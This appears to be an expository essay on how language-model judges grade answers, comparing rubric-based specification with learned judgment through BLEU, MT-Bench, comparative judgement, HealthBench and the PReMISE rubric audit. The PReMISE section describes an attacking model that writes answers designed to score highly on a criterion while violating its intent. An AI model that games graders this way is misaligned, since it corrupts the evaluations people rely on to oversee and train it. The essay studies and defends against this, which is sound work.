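# Whether language-model judges replace explicit evaluation criteria with learned judgment

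## How language models grade other models' answers

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. It receives a judge prompt, which contains a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it returns a score or a verdict, usually with a short explanation. The instructions may be a single sentence or a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, often with points or weights. Developers use judge models mainly for open-ended work such as essays, advice and conversation, where no program can check an answer the way it can check a sum.

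### Word-overlap formulas and human raters

Before judge models, the usual way to score a text automatically was to compare it with one that a person had written. BLEU, a formula that IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in human reference translations. For each sequence length n from one to four, the precision pₙ is the number of matching sequences divided by the number of sequences in the candidate. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP) that lowers the score of candidates shorter than the references:

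BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

ROUGE, a family of formulas that researchers use mostly for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Both are fully explicit, so anyone with the texts and the formula gets the same number.

The formulas do not measure meaning. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) worked through a machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Of its 18 words and punctuation marks, 15 match the references, as do 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.42. Cutting the sentence at every point where a pair fails to match and shuffling the pieces loses none of these matches. At least 40,320 orderings therefore get the same score, including one that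 begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm".

BLEU also gives no credit for a synonym unless one of the references contains it. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, one system produced "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott". Human raters ranked that system first and BLEU ranked it sixth. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among the machine's phrases and edited the result. BLEU scores correlated strongly with human ratings of adequacy across the six fully automatic systems (R² = 0.87), but only weakly when the edited system was included (R² = 0.14). BLEU can therefore rank similar systems well and still misjudge one that produces good translations in a different way.

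The simplest form of ROUGE has the same weakness. Lin (2004), who created ROUGE, compared two sentences that both share "police" and "the gunman" with a reference, but only one has these words in the reference's order. Counting matching word sequences gives both the same score. A variant that finds the longest series of matching words in the reference's order, allowing gaps, gives the correctly ordered sentence 3/4 and the other 2/4.

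These faults are tolerable for translation because good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but good replies to a request for advice may share almost none. According to a survey of the field, *Neural Language Generation* (2020), word-overlap scores show little or no correlation with human judgment in dialogue and summarization. Researchers kept using them because they require so few resources. A later review, *Text Generation* (2024), found BLEU in 69 papers and ROUGE in 46.

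Human raters understand what they read, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer who changes a model every week can't gather a panel for each new version.

### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models to rate answers. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, math and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The main judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The team had reason to expect this approach to work because developers had trained such models on people's choices between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), so the models should already have absorbed much of what people prefer.

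The default judge prompt is short. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It also warns the model not to let the order or length of the answers affect its verdict. It doesn't define or weight the six factors, and the words "such as" leave the list open.

To test the judge, the team collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%. When raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%. These results made the method respectable, but matching human agreement is a modest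 standard. Human raters often disagree about open-ended answers, so a judge can match their level of agreement without being right.

GPT-4 scored single answers in one condition and compared pairs in another, and in non-tied cases the two methods picked the same winner 97% of the time. Zheng and colleagues inferred from the close match between the methods, and with the human votes, that GPT-4 has a "relatively stable internal rubric". But both prompts contain the same six factors, so the agreement can't show how much of the stability came from GPT-4 and how much from the list.

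Judge models are now commonly used. *FairJudge* (2026) treats them as a practical way to evaluate models and train them on preferences. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, covers rubrics in benchmarks, reinforcement learning and safety work.

### One answer under three judge prompts

Judge prompts differ enormously in how much they spell out. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "I bought these headphones 45 days ago. Can I still return them?" The shop's policy, which is part of the chatbot's prompt, allows 30 days for electronics. The chatbot replies, in warm and well-organised prose, that the customer has a 60-day window and need only bring the receipt. (The invented 60-day window comes from an example by Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*.)

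The simplest judge prompts give no criteria, such as "Rate the quality of this answer from 1 to 10." A judge could follow this prompt and give an answer a 2 because its advice is false, or an 8 because it is friendly and easy to read. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judge models, includes a similarly minimal prompt for its "Vanilla" judge, which only has to choose which of two responses it prefers, with no explanation required.

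A second prompt might name a criterion: "Rate the factual accuracy of this answer from 1 to 5." Friendliness should then no longer affect the score. But the judge still has to determine what the facts are, and a 60-day window sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't check it against the policy. It also has to decide how much to lower the score for one false statement when the rest of the reply is true. Someone who thinks of accuracy as a proportion might give 3, while someone who thinks of the customer turned away at the counter would give 1.

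A full rubric describes the levels as well:

| Score | Agreement with the shop's policy (weight 2) | Clarity (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement about returns agrees with the policy | A customer could act on the answer after one reading |
| 3 | The main advice agrees with the policy but a detail is wrong | The advice is there but takes a second reading to find |
| 1 | The main advice contradicts the policy | A customer could not tell what to do |

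Under this rubric the reply should get 1 for policy and 5 for clarity, for a weighted average of (2 × 1 + 5) / 3, or about 2.3. The judge still has to notice that 60 is not 30, but after that the rubric's wording leaves it little discretion over the score. Scales that describe each level are older than judge models. In 2005, the people who rated translations for NIST used a five-point scale for how much of the reference's meaning a translation expressed: "All", "Most", "Much", "Little" or "None".

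Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. MT-Bench uses this kind, since its prompt lists six factors but the judge returns a single verdict covering all of them. An analytic rubric, like the table above, scores each dimension separately. An atomic rubric splits the dimensions into yes-or-no items, such as "The answer gives the return window for electronics as 30 days". Chen and colleagues consider the holistic kind a forerunner of true rubrics, which by their definition must be explicit, structured, divisible into separate criteria and open to independent checking.

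A judge prompt can also include a correct answer to compare against. Zheng and colleagues found that on math questions, GPT-4 under the default prompt accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The solution added no new criterion, but it gave the judge a firmer basis for applying the existing one.

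### Pointwise grading and pairwise comparison

All three prompts in the headphones example use pointwise grading, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pointwise grading requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models to rank. On one question, ranking six models takes six scores or 15 comparisons, and ranking a hundred takes 100 scores or 4,950 comparisons. But pointwise grading can miss small differences between good answers, giving both an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a developer changes the judge model. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but measurements of judge bias show that the order of the two answers often affects the verdict. Evaluators commonly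 run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Pointwise scores can be turned into a comparison by picking the answer with the higher score. Reward models, which developers train to output a number for each answer, usually work this way. Turning a comparison into scores is harder, because a single verdict that A beats B doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were useless.

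### What comes from the rubric and what comes from the judge

In Roy and colleagues' notation, J(p, x; r) is the score that judge J gives to answer x to prompt p under rubric r. In the example, p is the customer's question together with the shop's policy, x is the chatbot's reply, and r is whichever set of grading instructions the judge received. Pairwise comparison adds a second answer, y, and J(p, x, y; r) is a verdict instead of a score.

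Researchers can test how much of the score comes from r and how much from J by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They can reword the rubric for the same judge, which would not change the scores if J alone determined them. They can also keep the rubric and change the judge, as *JudgeBench* does when it runs one prompt on a series of models. All competent judges would then return the same score if r alone determined it. But r can't always determine the score alone, because it is nearly empty in the bare prompt and the judge still returns a number. Any standard behind that number must come from learned judgment, a disposition to grade that the model acquired in training and did not derive from criteria in the prompt.

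A rubric affects a score only through the judge that interprets it, so it may not be possible to divide the score into a percentage due to the rubric and a percentage due to the judge's learned judgment. It helps to divide the grading standard into parts and look for the source of each.

### Selection, application and combination

A grading standard has to select the criteria that count, apply them by determining whether, or how far, an answer meets each one, and combine the results into one verdict. The headphones rubric lists policy and clarity as criteria and leaves out tone. Its level descriptions guide how a judge applies each criterion, and its weights determine how the scores are combined. Combination can matter as much as selection and application. With equal weights, the false but clear reply would score 3, the middle of the scale. It would score 1 under a rule that no answer may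 score higher overall than it does on policy.

A formal specification is a standard that fixes all three parts in advance, leaving no discretion to whoever applies it. BLEU is one example. It selects sequences of one to four words, applies them by counting matches, and combines the counts by formula. Another example is a unit test, a short program that checks whether code behaves as intended. A test of a sorting function might feed it the list 3, 1, 2 and pass it only if the output is 1, 2, 3. This test leaves no room for judgment, but it may still be a poor one, since a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass. The person who writes a formal specification may specify the wrong thing, which is roughly what happened with BLEU.

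The criterion "is clear and helpful" selects two qualities but leaves open how to apply them. An answer could be clear to a specialist or to a child, and helpful for what the user asked or for what the user needed. The criterion also leaves open how to combine the two qualities, such as how a clear but useless answer compares with a muddled one that solves the problem. A person or a judge model can grade by this criterion, but each has to supply what it leaves out. The headphones rubric lies somewhere between this criterion and the unit test. Its arithmetic is fixed, and "contradicts the policy" is easy to apply to a promise of 60 days but harder to apply to a reply that returns are "usually fine within a month or so".

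There are three views of how language models grade answers. The first is that learned judgment has replaced stated criteria, so a judge model grades by a standard it learned in training and the rubric mostly just prompts it to apply that standard. The second is that rubrics are formal specifications written in ordinary language, which a competent judge model carries out much as a computer runs a program. The third is that applying any criterion takes judgment, even when the rubric strictly defines which criteria count and how to combine their scores.

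## The view that learned judgment has replaced stated criteria

On this view, a judge model grades answers much as an experienced teacher grades essays. Having read thousands of essays, the teacher can often tell that one is good before listing its merits. A language model has learned from far more writing than any teacher could read, so it can already recognise quality, and the judge prompt only directs its attention. The prompt can use a word such as "helpful" without defining it because the model has already learned what the word refers to. GPT-4's results on MT-Bench fit this account, since the judge prompt listed factors without defining any of them.

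The argument is older than language models. Education researchers have long disagreed about whether a marking scheme can capture what a good marker notices.

### The case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that using fixed lists of criteria would give many complex student works the wrong grade even if markers made no mistakes. He was discussing tasks with no single correct response, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. He compared analytic grading, in which the marker combines separate scores for each criterion into a grade, with holistic grading, in which the marker grades the whole work first and gives reasons afterwards.

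Sadler's evidence came from conversations with university teachers, not from an experiment. Some had read work they thought brilliant that did not excel on every criterion, and others had read mediocre work that did well on all of them. In such cases, teachers commonly adjusted the criterion scores until the total matched the grade they believed in. In 1963, three researchers had described novice markers doing something similar, settling on a total from their general impression and then dividing the points among the categories. On the completed form, the grade appears to come from the criterion scores, although the marker chose the grade first. A judge model's criterion scores could mislead in the same way.

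Lists of criteria for grading essays commonly contain 6 to 12 items, but Sadler collected more than 50 criteria from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Any usable list therefore leaves most criteria out, sometimes including the one that captures a work's decisive merit. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion, and a marker who follows the rubric strictly can't count it. Some criteria may be impossible to put into words, and people learn to recognise them only through experience.

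It is uncertain how to apply stated criteria because the meaning of words such as "coherence" depends on context. Two markers may interpret them differently, and criteria that seemed distinct on paper become hard to separate during marking. Adding up weighted scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so an essay that answers the wrong question still earns credit for its polish. Addition ignores cases in which two qualities together are worth more, or less, than their separate scores suggest, and even six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact in this way.

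Sadler proposed a strict test for a list of criteria. The list passes if nobody can find an outstanding work that falls short of excellence on at least one criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but still not good. It is hard to imagine a list of criteria for essays that would pass.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in judge models, where a rubric that names the dimensions to grade also lets the judge ignore everything else. This supports the complaint about preset criteria, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that learned judgment has replaced them, because a judge that stops assessing whatever the rubric omits is still following the rubric.

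Sadler did not think that traditional holistic marking was sound either. Its known faults include grades that depend on the quality of the previous essay or on what the marker knows about the student. The article concluded only that better forms of holistic grading deserved research.

### Comparison without criteria

In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004), a researcher at the Cambridge examinations syndicate, objected that exam boards split one judgment of quality into many tiny ones and add up the marks, with no good reason to expect the sum to equal the quality. Pollitt proposed a more radical change, in which examiners would receive students' scripts in pairs and report only which was better.

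Pollitt argues against asking examiners to rate each script as a whole, citing the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that "there is no absolute judgment". A marker who gives an essay 4 out of 5 is comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined, and these differ from marker to marker. If a harsh marker and a lenient one compare the same two essays side by side, they should make the same choice, because each applies their own standard to both essays.

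The method goes back to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to build a scale from choices. Suppose people compare samples of handwriting. The excellence that a person perceives in a sample varies from one occasion to the next, around a most common value. If two samples are far apart in quality, the better one wins almost every time, and if they are close, the wins are more evenly split. The proportion of wins therefore measures the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law,

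S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the samples and x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of wins for sample 1. If sample 1 wins 84% of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the samples are about 1.4 units apart. The unit is the spread of perceived excellence for a single sample.

The experimenter has to name the quality that people should compare, but it can be as broad as "excellence" and needs no definition. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, accepted that there is therefore no objective criterion for whether a choice is correct. His law of comparative judgment uses only the proportions of similar choices.

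### A scale built from choices alone

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, does the same job with a simpler curve. It gives essays A and B the quality values a and b, and sets

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The probability depends only on the difference between a and b. If a harsh judge lowers both a and b by h, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor, exp(−h), so the probability stays the same.

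Suppose a group of teachers compares three essays, each pair 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Only differences matter, so we can set c = 0. B beats C twice as often as it loses, so exp(b) = 2 and b = 0.69. A beats B twice as often as it loses, so exp(a) = 4 and a = 1.39. These values imply that A beats C with probability 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, or 12 times in 15, which matches the teachers' choices. Real choices seldom fit this neatly, so a computer looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

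Suppose the teachers compare a fourth essay, D, only with B, and it loses 12 times out of 15. Its odds of beating B are 1 to 4, so exp(d) = 0.5 and d = −0.69. The model predicts that A would beat D in 8 comparisons out of 9, although nobody has compared the two. The teachers have placed four essays on a scale, with measurable distances between them, without stating a criterion.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, tested the method on 564 geography essays with 23 teachers and examiners. The resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. That figure is probably too high, because the system chose pairs of essays based on its current estimates of their quality, and this can inflate the coefficient. The paper also presents evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging. Comparing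 essays without written criteria seems to require judges who already share a standard, and examiners learn theirs partly by training on written criteria. A language model may also learn its standard partly from written criteria, since its training text includes many reviews, marking guides and style manuals.

The claim that people compare better than they rate has less support than the popularity of comparative judgement suggests. Critics say that advocates usually cite only Thurstone and Laming for it, according to *Comparative Judgement*, an explainer from the English exam board AQA. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, argue that the literature treats the underlying psychology superficially. An *Editorial* (2022) in the Cambridge journal *Research Matters* reports that some judges could compare scripts only by marking them,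 even when told not to. But pooling many comparisons can produce a consistent scale even if people compare no better than they rate, because random errors partly cancel.

### Models that write their own rubrics

If models have learned a standard of their own, they should be able to write sensible criteria without being given any, and to apply them consistently. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5. Each model received a task description, sometimes with examples, and wrote criteria with definitions and scoring scales. The models then used the criteria to score texts that people had already scored. The texts came from four datasets: replies to instructions, casual dialogue, summaries of news articles and summaries of biomedical papers.

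Given only the task description, the models wrote five or six criteria per dataset on average. Depending on the model, between 67% and 92% of these matched a criterion in the human rubrics. The models had evidently already learned a fair amount about what people look for.

Siro and colleagues measured a model's consistency by having it apply the same rubric with and without sample scores in the prompt. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.71 when the models used their own criteria and 0.76 when they used human ones. Siro and colleagues conclude that models interpret their own rubrics best, but on this measure the models were no more consistent with their own criteria than with human ones.

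The team then gave all the models rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama and measured how well the models' scores agreed. The table gives the range of intraclass correlations across criteria, where 1 means perfect agreement and a value close to 0 means almost none. The last row compares each model with human raters.

| Measure | Dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among models, Llama's rubric | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
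| Agreement among models, GPT-4o's rubric | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Correlation with human scores, human rubric | 0.77 to 0.82 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

Siro and colleagues describe evaluation as a "learned linguistic capability" that is consistent within models but fragmented across them, and suggest that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". The dialogue results fit the claim of consistency better than the claim of fragmentation, since the models largely agreed. On biomedical summaries, the models hardly agreed with each other, but they also failed to match the experts. They could have lacked the biomedical knowledge to grade the summaries, rather than applied different standards. GPT-4o-mini's two sets of scores on these summaries had a correlation of only 0.25 under its own rubric, which looks more like difficulty with the material than a consistent dialect. All five models date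 from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on technical text.

### Whether an unstated standard counts as judgment

The main objection to this view is that a disposition nobody can inspect or contest is not yet judgment. A student who gets a low grade can ask the teacher why, point to a passage the teacher overlooked, and perhaps get the grade changed. A judge model also generates reasons, but they may have little to do with what produced the score.

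Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) present evidence of such a gap in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. They had three leading judge models grade the work of 32 language models on 100 tasks at 11 randomness settings, producing 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less about individual answers (0.72). Song and colleagues conclude that the judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on surface features. The judges were also least consistent on the best answers, where an experienced reader's judgment should be most useful.

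Defenders of the view can reply that human experts also state only part of what guides their judgment. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), which describes an automated marking system, points out that some of teachers' professional knowledge is written down, for example in descriptions of grade levels, but that teachers apply even this part quickly and informally, drawing on experience. *A new comparative judgement (CJ) approach*, a Cambridge study, reports that judges in earlier research used different criteria even when they had guidance documents. Few people would deny that these teachers are exercising judgment.

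A judge who gives no reasons can also be checked. Pollitt describes an examiner who preferred a script that had only an 8.6% chance of winning, according to the other comparisons. The system flags the choice so that someone can look at it again. The same check would work on judge models, but, as Pollitt notes, it can detect a bias only if the judges don't all share it equally. If every judge model favoured long answers, their choices would produce a very consistent scale that partly measured length.

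The reply therefore works against the demand that a judge state its whole standard, since no expert could do that. It works less well against the demand that people be able to contest a verdict. A good teacher can change a grade in response to a sound objection that the marking scheme didn't anticipate. To claim the same of a judge model, someone would have to show that it changes its verdict in response to sound objections but not merely confident ones.

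### What the view predicts

If the standard lies in the judge and not in the rubric, changing the judge should change many verdicts, at least when the two models have learned different standards. There is some evidence of this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judge models gave the same verdict in about 86% of repeated trials even at a setting that makes their output vary, yet different judges disagreed on a fair number of items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found substantial disagreement between judges that were each reasonably self-consistent, though the judges agreed more about explicit features, such as whether an answer refused a request, than about cultural sensitivity. The choice of judge seems to matter most when the criterion leaves the most room for interpretation.

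Song and colleagues found that a shared rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of the judges' total agreement. A shared rubric should do little to reconcile judges who disagree because they have learned different standards. The result is also hard to explain if the prompt merely directs attention.

If learned judgment has replaced stated criteria, rewording the criteria should change few verdicts. A fair test compares prompts that name the same qualities in different words or in different detail. For example, "Rate the factual accuracy of this answer" should produce nearly the same scores as a page of instructions on what counts as an error and how much each error should lower the score. Replacing accuracy with friendliness would not test the view, because it directs the judge to a different quality.

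## The view that rubrics are formal specifications written in ordinary language

The opposite view is that the written criteria determine the grade and the judge model only applies them. The rubric is in English because nobody can write Python that reliably detects whether a reply tells a doctor to call for help, so a judge model has to read the reply instead.

Some researchers hold this view because they want rubrics to work as formal specifications. Others agree that rubrics are meant to work that way but see this as their flaw.

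### Four properties of a rubric

Chen and colleagues write that rubrics have become "executable specifications". Their definition of a rubric has four properties: explicitness, structuredness, decomposability and verifiability. Decomposability means that the criteria are independent of one another, and verifiability means that the rubric is designed so evaluators can check each criterion separately and get the same result again.

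These properties come close to a formal specification but don't guarantee one. An explicit list settles which criteria count. Structure may settle how they combine, though *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a rubric can define every criterion and still leave open how to resolve conflicts between them. How the criteria are applied depends on verifiability, which is a design goal, and judges can still read a criterion differently even if it was designed for reproducible checking.

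### HealthBench's scoring rule

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the clearest attempts to grade by specification. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for each one. Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, never zero. A judge model marks each criterion as met (z = 1) or not met (z = 0), and a formula does the rest:

score = (p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₘzₘ) / (sum of the positive p values)

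Here p is a criterion's point value and m is the number of criteria. Criteria with negative points describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points. The denominator excludes these criteria, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores 1.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) graded their own medical assistant this way. In one conversation, a clinician described a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed whose blood pressure kept dropping even after an infusion of clotting factor. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor but did not tell the clinician to call for help.

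| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The points add up to −3 and the positive values to 25, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12. The reply would have scored 17/25, or 0.68, if it had opened with an instruction to call the rapid response team, and 7/25, or 0.28, if that instruction had come in the fifth sentence. Omitting the instruction lowers the score by 0.8 compared with opening with it, because the omission affects two criteria.

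The physicians chose the criteria and the formula combines them, so the judge determines neither. Anyone with the same four verdicts and the same formula gets −0.12. However, users of the benchmark have written the formula differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to zero for each response, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps them negative. Averaged with a second response that scores 0.60, this reply gives 0.30 under the first rule and 0.24 under the second. Anyone can find this discrepancy by reading the two formulas and then correct for it.

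Some criteria take more judgment to apply than others. Checking "Mentions fluid resuscitation" is almost a keyword search. The criterion about dosing takes a little more thought, because the reply discussed dosage and advised adjusting it to the patient's factor levels but gave no figure. In a different conversation, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to provide any more information. One criterion awards a fixed 5 points for "appropriate hedging", but a judge has to decide how much hedging is appropriate for someone who has asked for none.

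Developers can add instructions about how to read the criteria. The HealthBench judge prompt in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from Peking University and Tencent, includes an instruction for criteria that contain phrases like "such as". A response meets such a criterion if it addresses the core requirement, even if it omits some of the examples. This probably prevents some silly verdicts, but the judge must then identify the core requirement, and it would also have to apply any further rule for doing so.

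### Editing a rubric like a program

Roy and colleagues at Amazon call rubrics "measurement specifications" because changing the rubric changes what a given judge measures. A developer can therefore treat a bad score as a bug and edit the rubric. The team focuses on rubrics meant for many different prompts, where one badly worded criterion can distort a whole benchmark.

Their system, PReMISE, first drafts a rubric from pairs of answers between which people have already chosen. A model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers differ, and the system then merges near-duplicates and selects from what remains. On one dataset this reduced a pool of 3,151 criteria to 20. PReMISE can then audit this rubric, or anyone else's, on four axes:

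- **Structural adequacy.** Three judge models vote on whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be checked from the prompt and response, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** The audit measures whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its own verdicts, and whether the results survive a paraphrase of the criterion.
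- **Preference fit.** A judge with the rubric should pick the answers that people picked. The audit also measures how many of the criteria apply to a typical prompt.
- **Adversarial robustness.** An attacking model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. The "verified fool rate" is the share of these answers that get at least 7 out of 10 and that a second model, which does not see the score, confirms as violations.

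The team compared PReMISE with five earlier methods for producing rubrics. Four of them (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from human choices, and AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The table gives averages over four datasets. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Source of the rubric | Design checks passed, out of 5 | Agreement between judges | Verified fool rate | Match with human choices |
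|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |

No source of criteria scores best on every measure. Auto-Rubric's criteria are the hardest to exploit and match human choices best, but judges agree least about how to apply them. In the first two columns, CritiQ's criteria pass the most design checks but produce the second-lowest agreement, while AutoRule's pass the fewest and produce fairly good agreement. Six sources are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if a well-written criterion determined its own verdict. When one judge compared the same pairs five times under PReMISE's criteria, at a setting that varies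 its output, its verdicts also varied for 26% of the pairs.

The audit led to two repairs. The original selection favoured criteria on which the two answers often differ, but some of these are poor predictors of which answer people prefer. Answers often differ in length, for example, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. The team kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This raised agreement with human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%, about level with Auto-Rubric, without changing the wording of any criterion. However, the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

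The second repair rewrites the criteria. A model receives examples of answers that a criterion wrongly accepted or rejected, and proposes edits from a fixed set. It might add a condition for when the criterion applies, a clause naming something not to reward, or a maximum score for answers with a certain fault. It might also replace an abstract word with something a judge can observe. The system accepts an edit only if fewer attacks succeed and agreement between judges does not drop much. The verified fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

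This is good evidence that the text matters. The judge was the same before and after, so its learned standard can't explain why fewer attacks succeeded. Still, more than a third of the attacks succeeded against the improved criteria. The exact rates are uncertain because the verifier makes mistakes. When it called an answer a violation, a majority of three human annotators agreed 73% of the time. Each repair also did little for the problem the other addressed. Rewriting left agreement with human choices at 64.9%, and reselecting left the fool rate at 43%.

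PReMISE's criteria were more detailed than AgentEval's, but before the repair they were also easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues think the detail gave the attacker a clear target. This weakness matters more when developers use rubric scores to train models.

### Dreyfus on relevance

The critics' case draws on an older dispute about symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of a 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) argued that this approach fails because nobody can list in advance what will be relevant to a situation.

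Dreyfus's example is betting on horses. People usually consider a horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition, and Dreyfus accepted that a program with only these facts might beat the average gambler. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. A gambler who hears about the fight can see that it matters. Programmers could store more facts, but they would also have to anticipate how each one might be relevant. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who pointed out that nobody recording the fact that people often perform badly after a death in the family would think to label it as information about horse racing.

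The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the situation and on what someone is trying to do, so any fact could be relevant to something.
2. Nobody can therefore write a complete list of relevant facts in advance.
3. A program that works only from explicit facts and rules must either examine every stored fact for relevance, which would take forever, or exclude some.
4. A program that excludes some will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person with the same information.

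Adding rules doesn't help, because the added rules have exceptions. In the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) discussed a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday and Penny warns her that he already has one. To explain the warning, a program might use the rule that people don't want two of the same thing. But people do want more marbles, unless they already have too many.

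The first two steps carry over to a list of criteria. Suppose a reply to the haemophilia case satisfies all three positive criteria and then recommends aspirin for the pain. This is dangerous advice because aspirin interferes with clotting, but none of the four criteria mentions it, so the reply scores 25/25. Whoever wrote the list did not think of aspirin. They could add it, but the list would still miss a reply that recommended ibuprofen, which also interferes with clotting.

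The third step does not carry over, because a model reads the criteria. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrasted symbolic AI with neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples without programmed rules. Judge models are neural networks. A judge given the criterion "Contains advice that could harm this patient", worth −10 points, may well recognise the aspirin as harmful, even though the rubric doesn't link aspirin to joint bleeds. It would be doing roughly what the gambler does on hearing about the fight.

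The argument succeeds against selection but fails against application, at least as an argument that machines can't do it. But this defense of application weakens the view that rubrics are formal specifications, because the broad criterion catches the aspirin only because the judge uses learned judgment to determine what counts as harm. A narrow criterion such as "Recommends aspirin" requires almost no judgment, but it misses ibuprofen. A rubric can include both kinds, and good rubrics probably do, but every gap that a broad criterion closes is closed by relying on the judge's learned judgment.

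This problem is worse when people write the rubric before seeing the prompts. HealthBench's physicians wrote theirs for particular conversations, so they had to anticipate only the possible answers. Someone writing a reusable rubric has to anticipate the prompts as well. On one of PReMISE's datasets, about 58% of PReMISE's 20 criteria applied to a typical prompt, compared with 3% of Auto-Rubric's. AgentEval had few criteria and 82% of them applied, but they were so generic that they fitted prompts from another dataset even better than prompts from their own.

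### Construct underrepresentation

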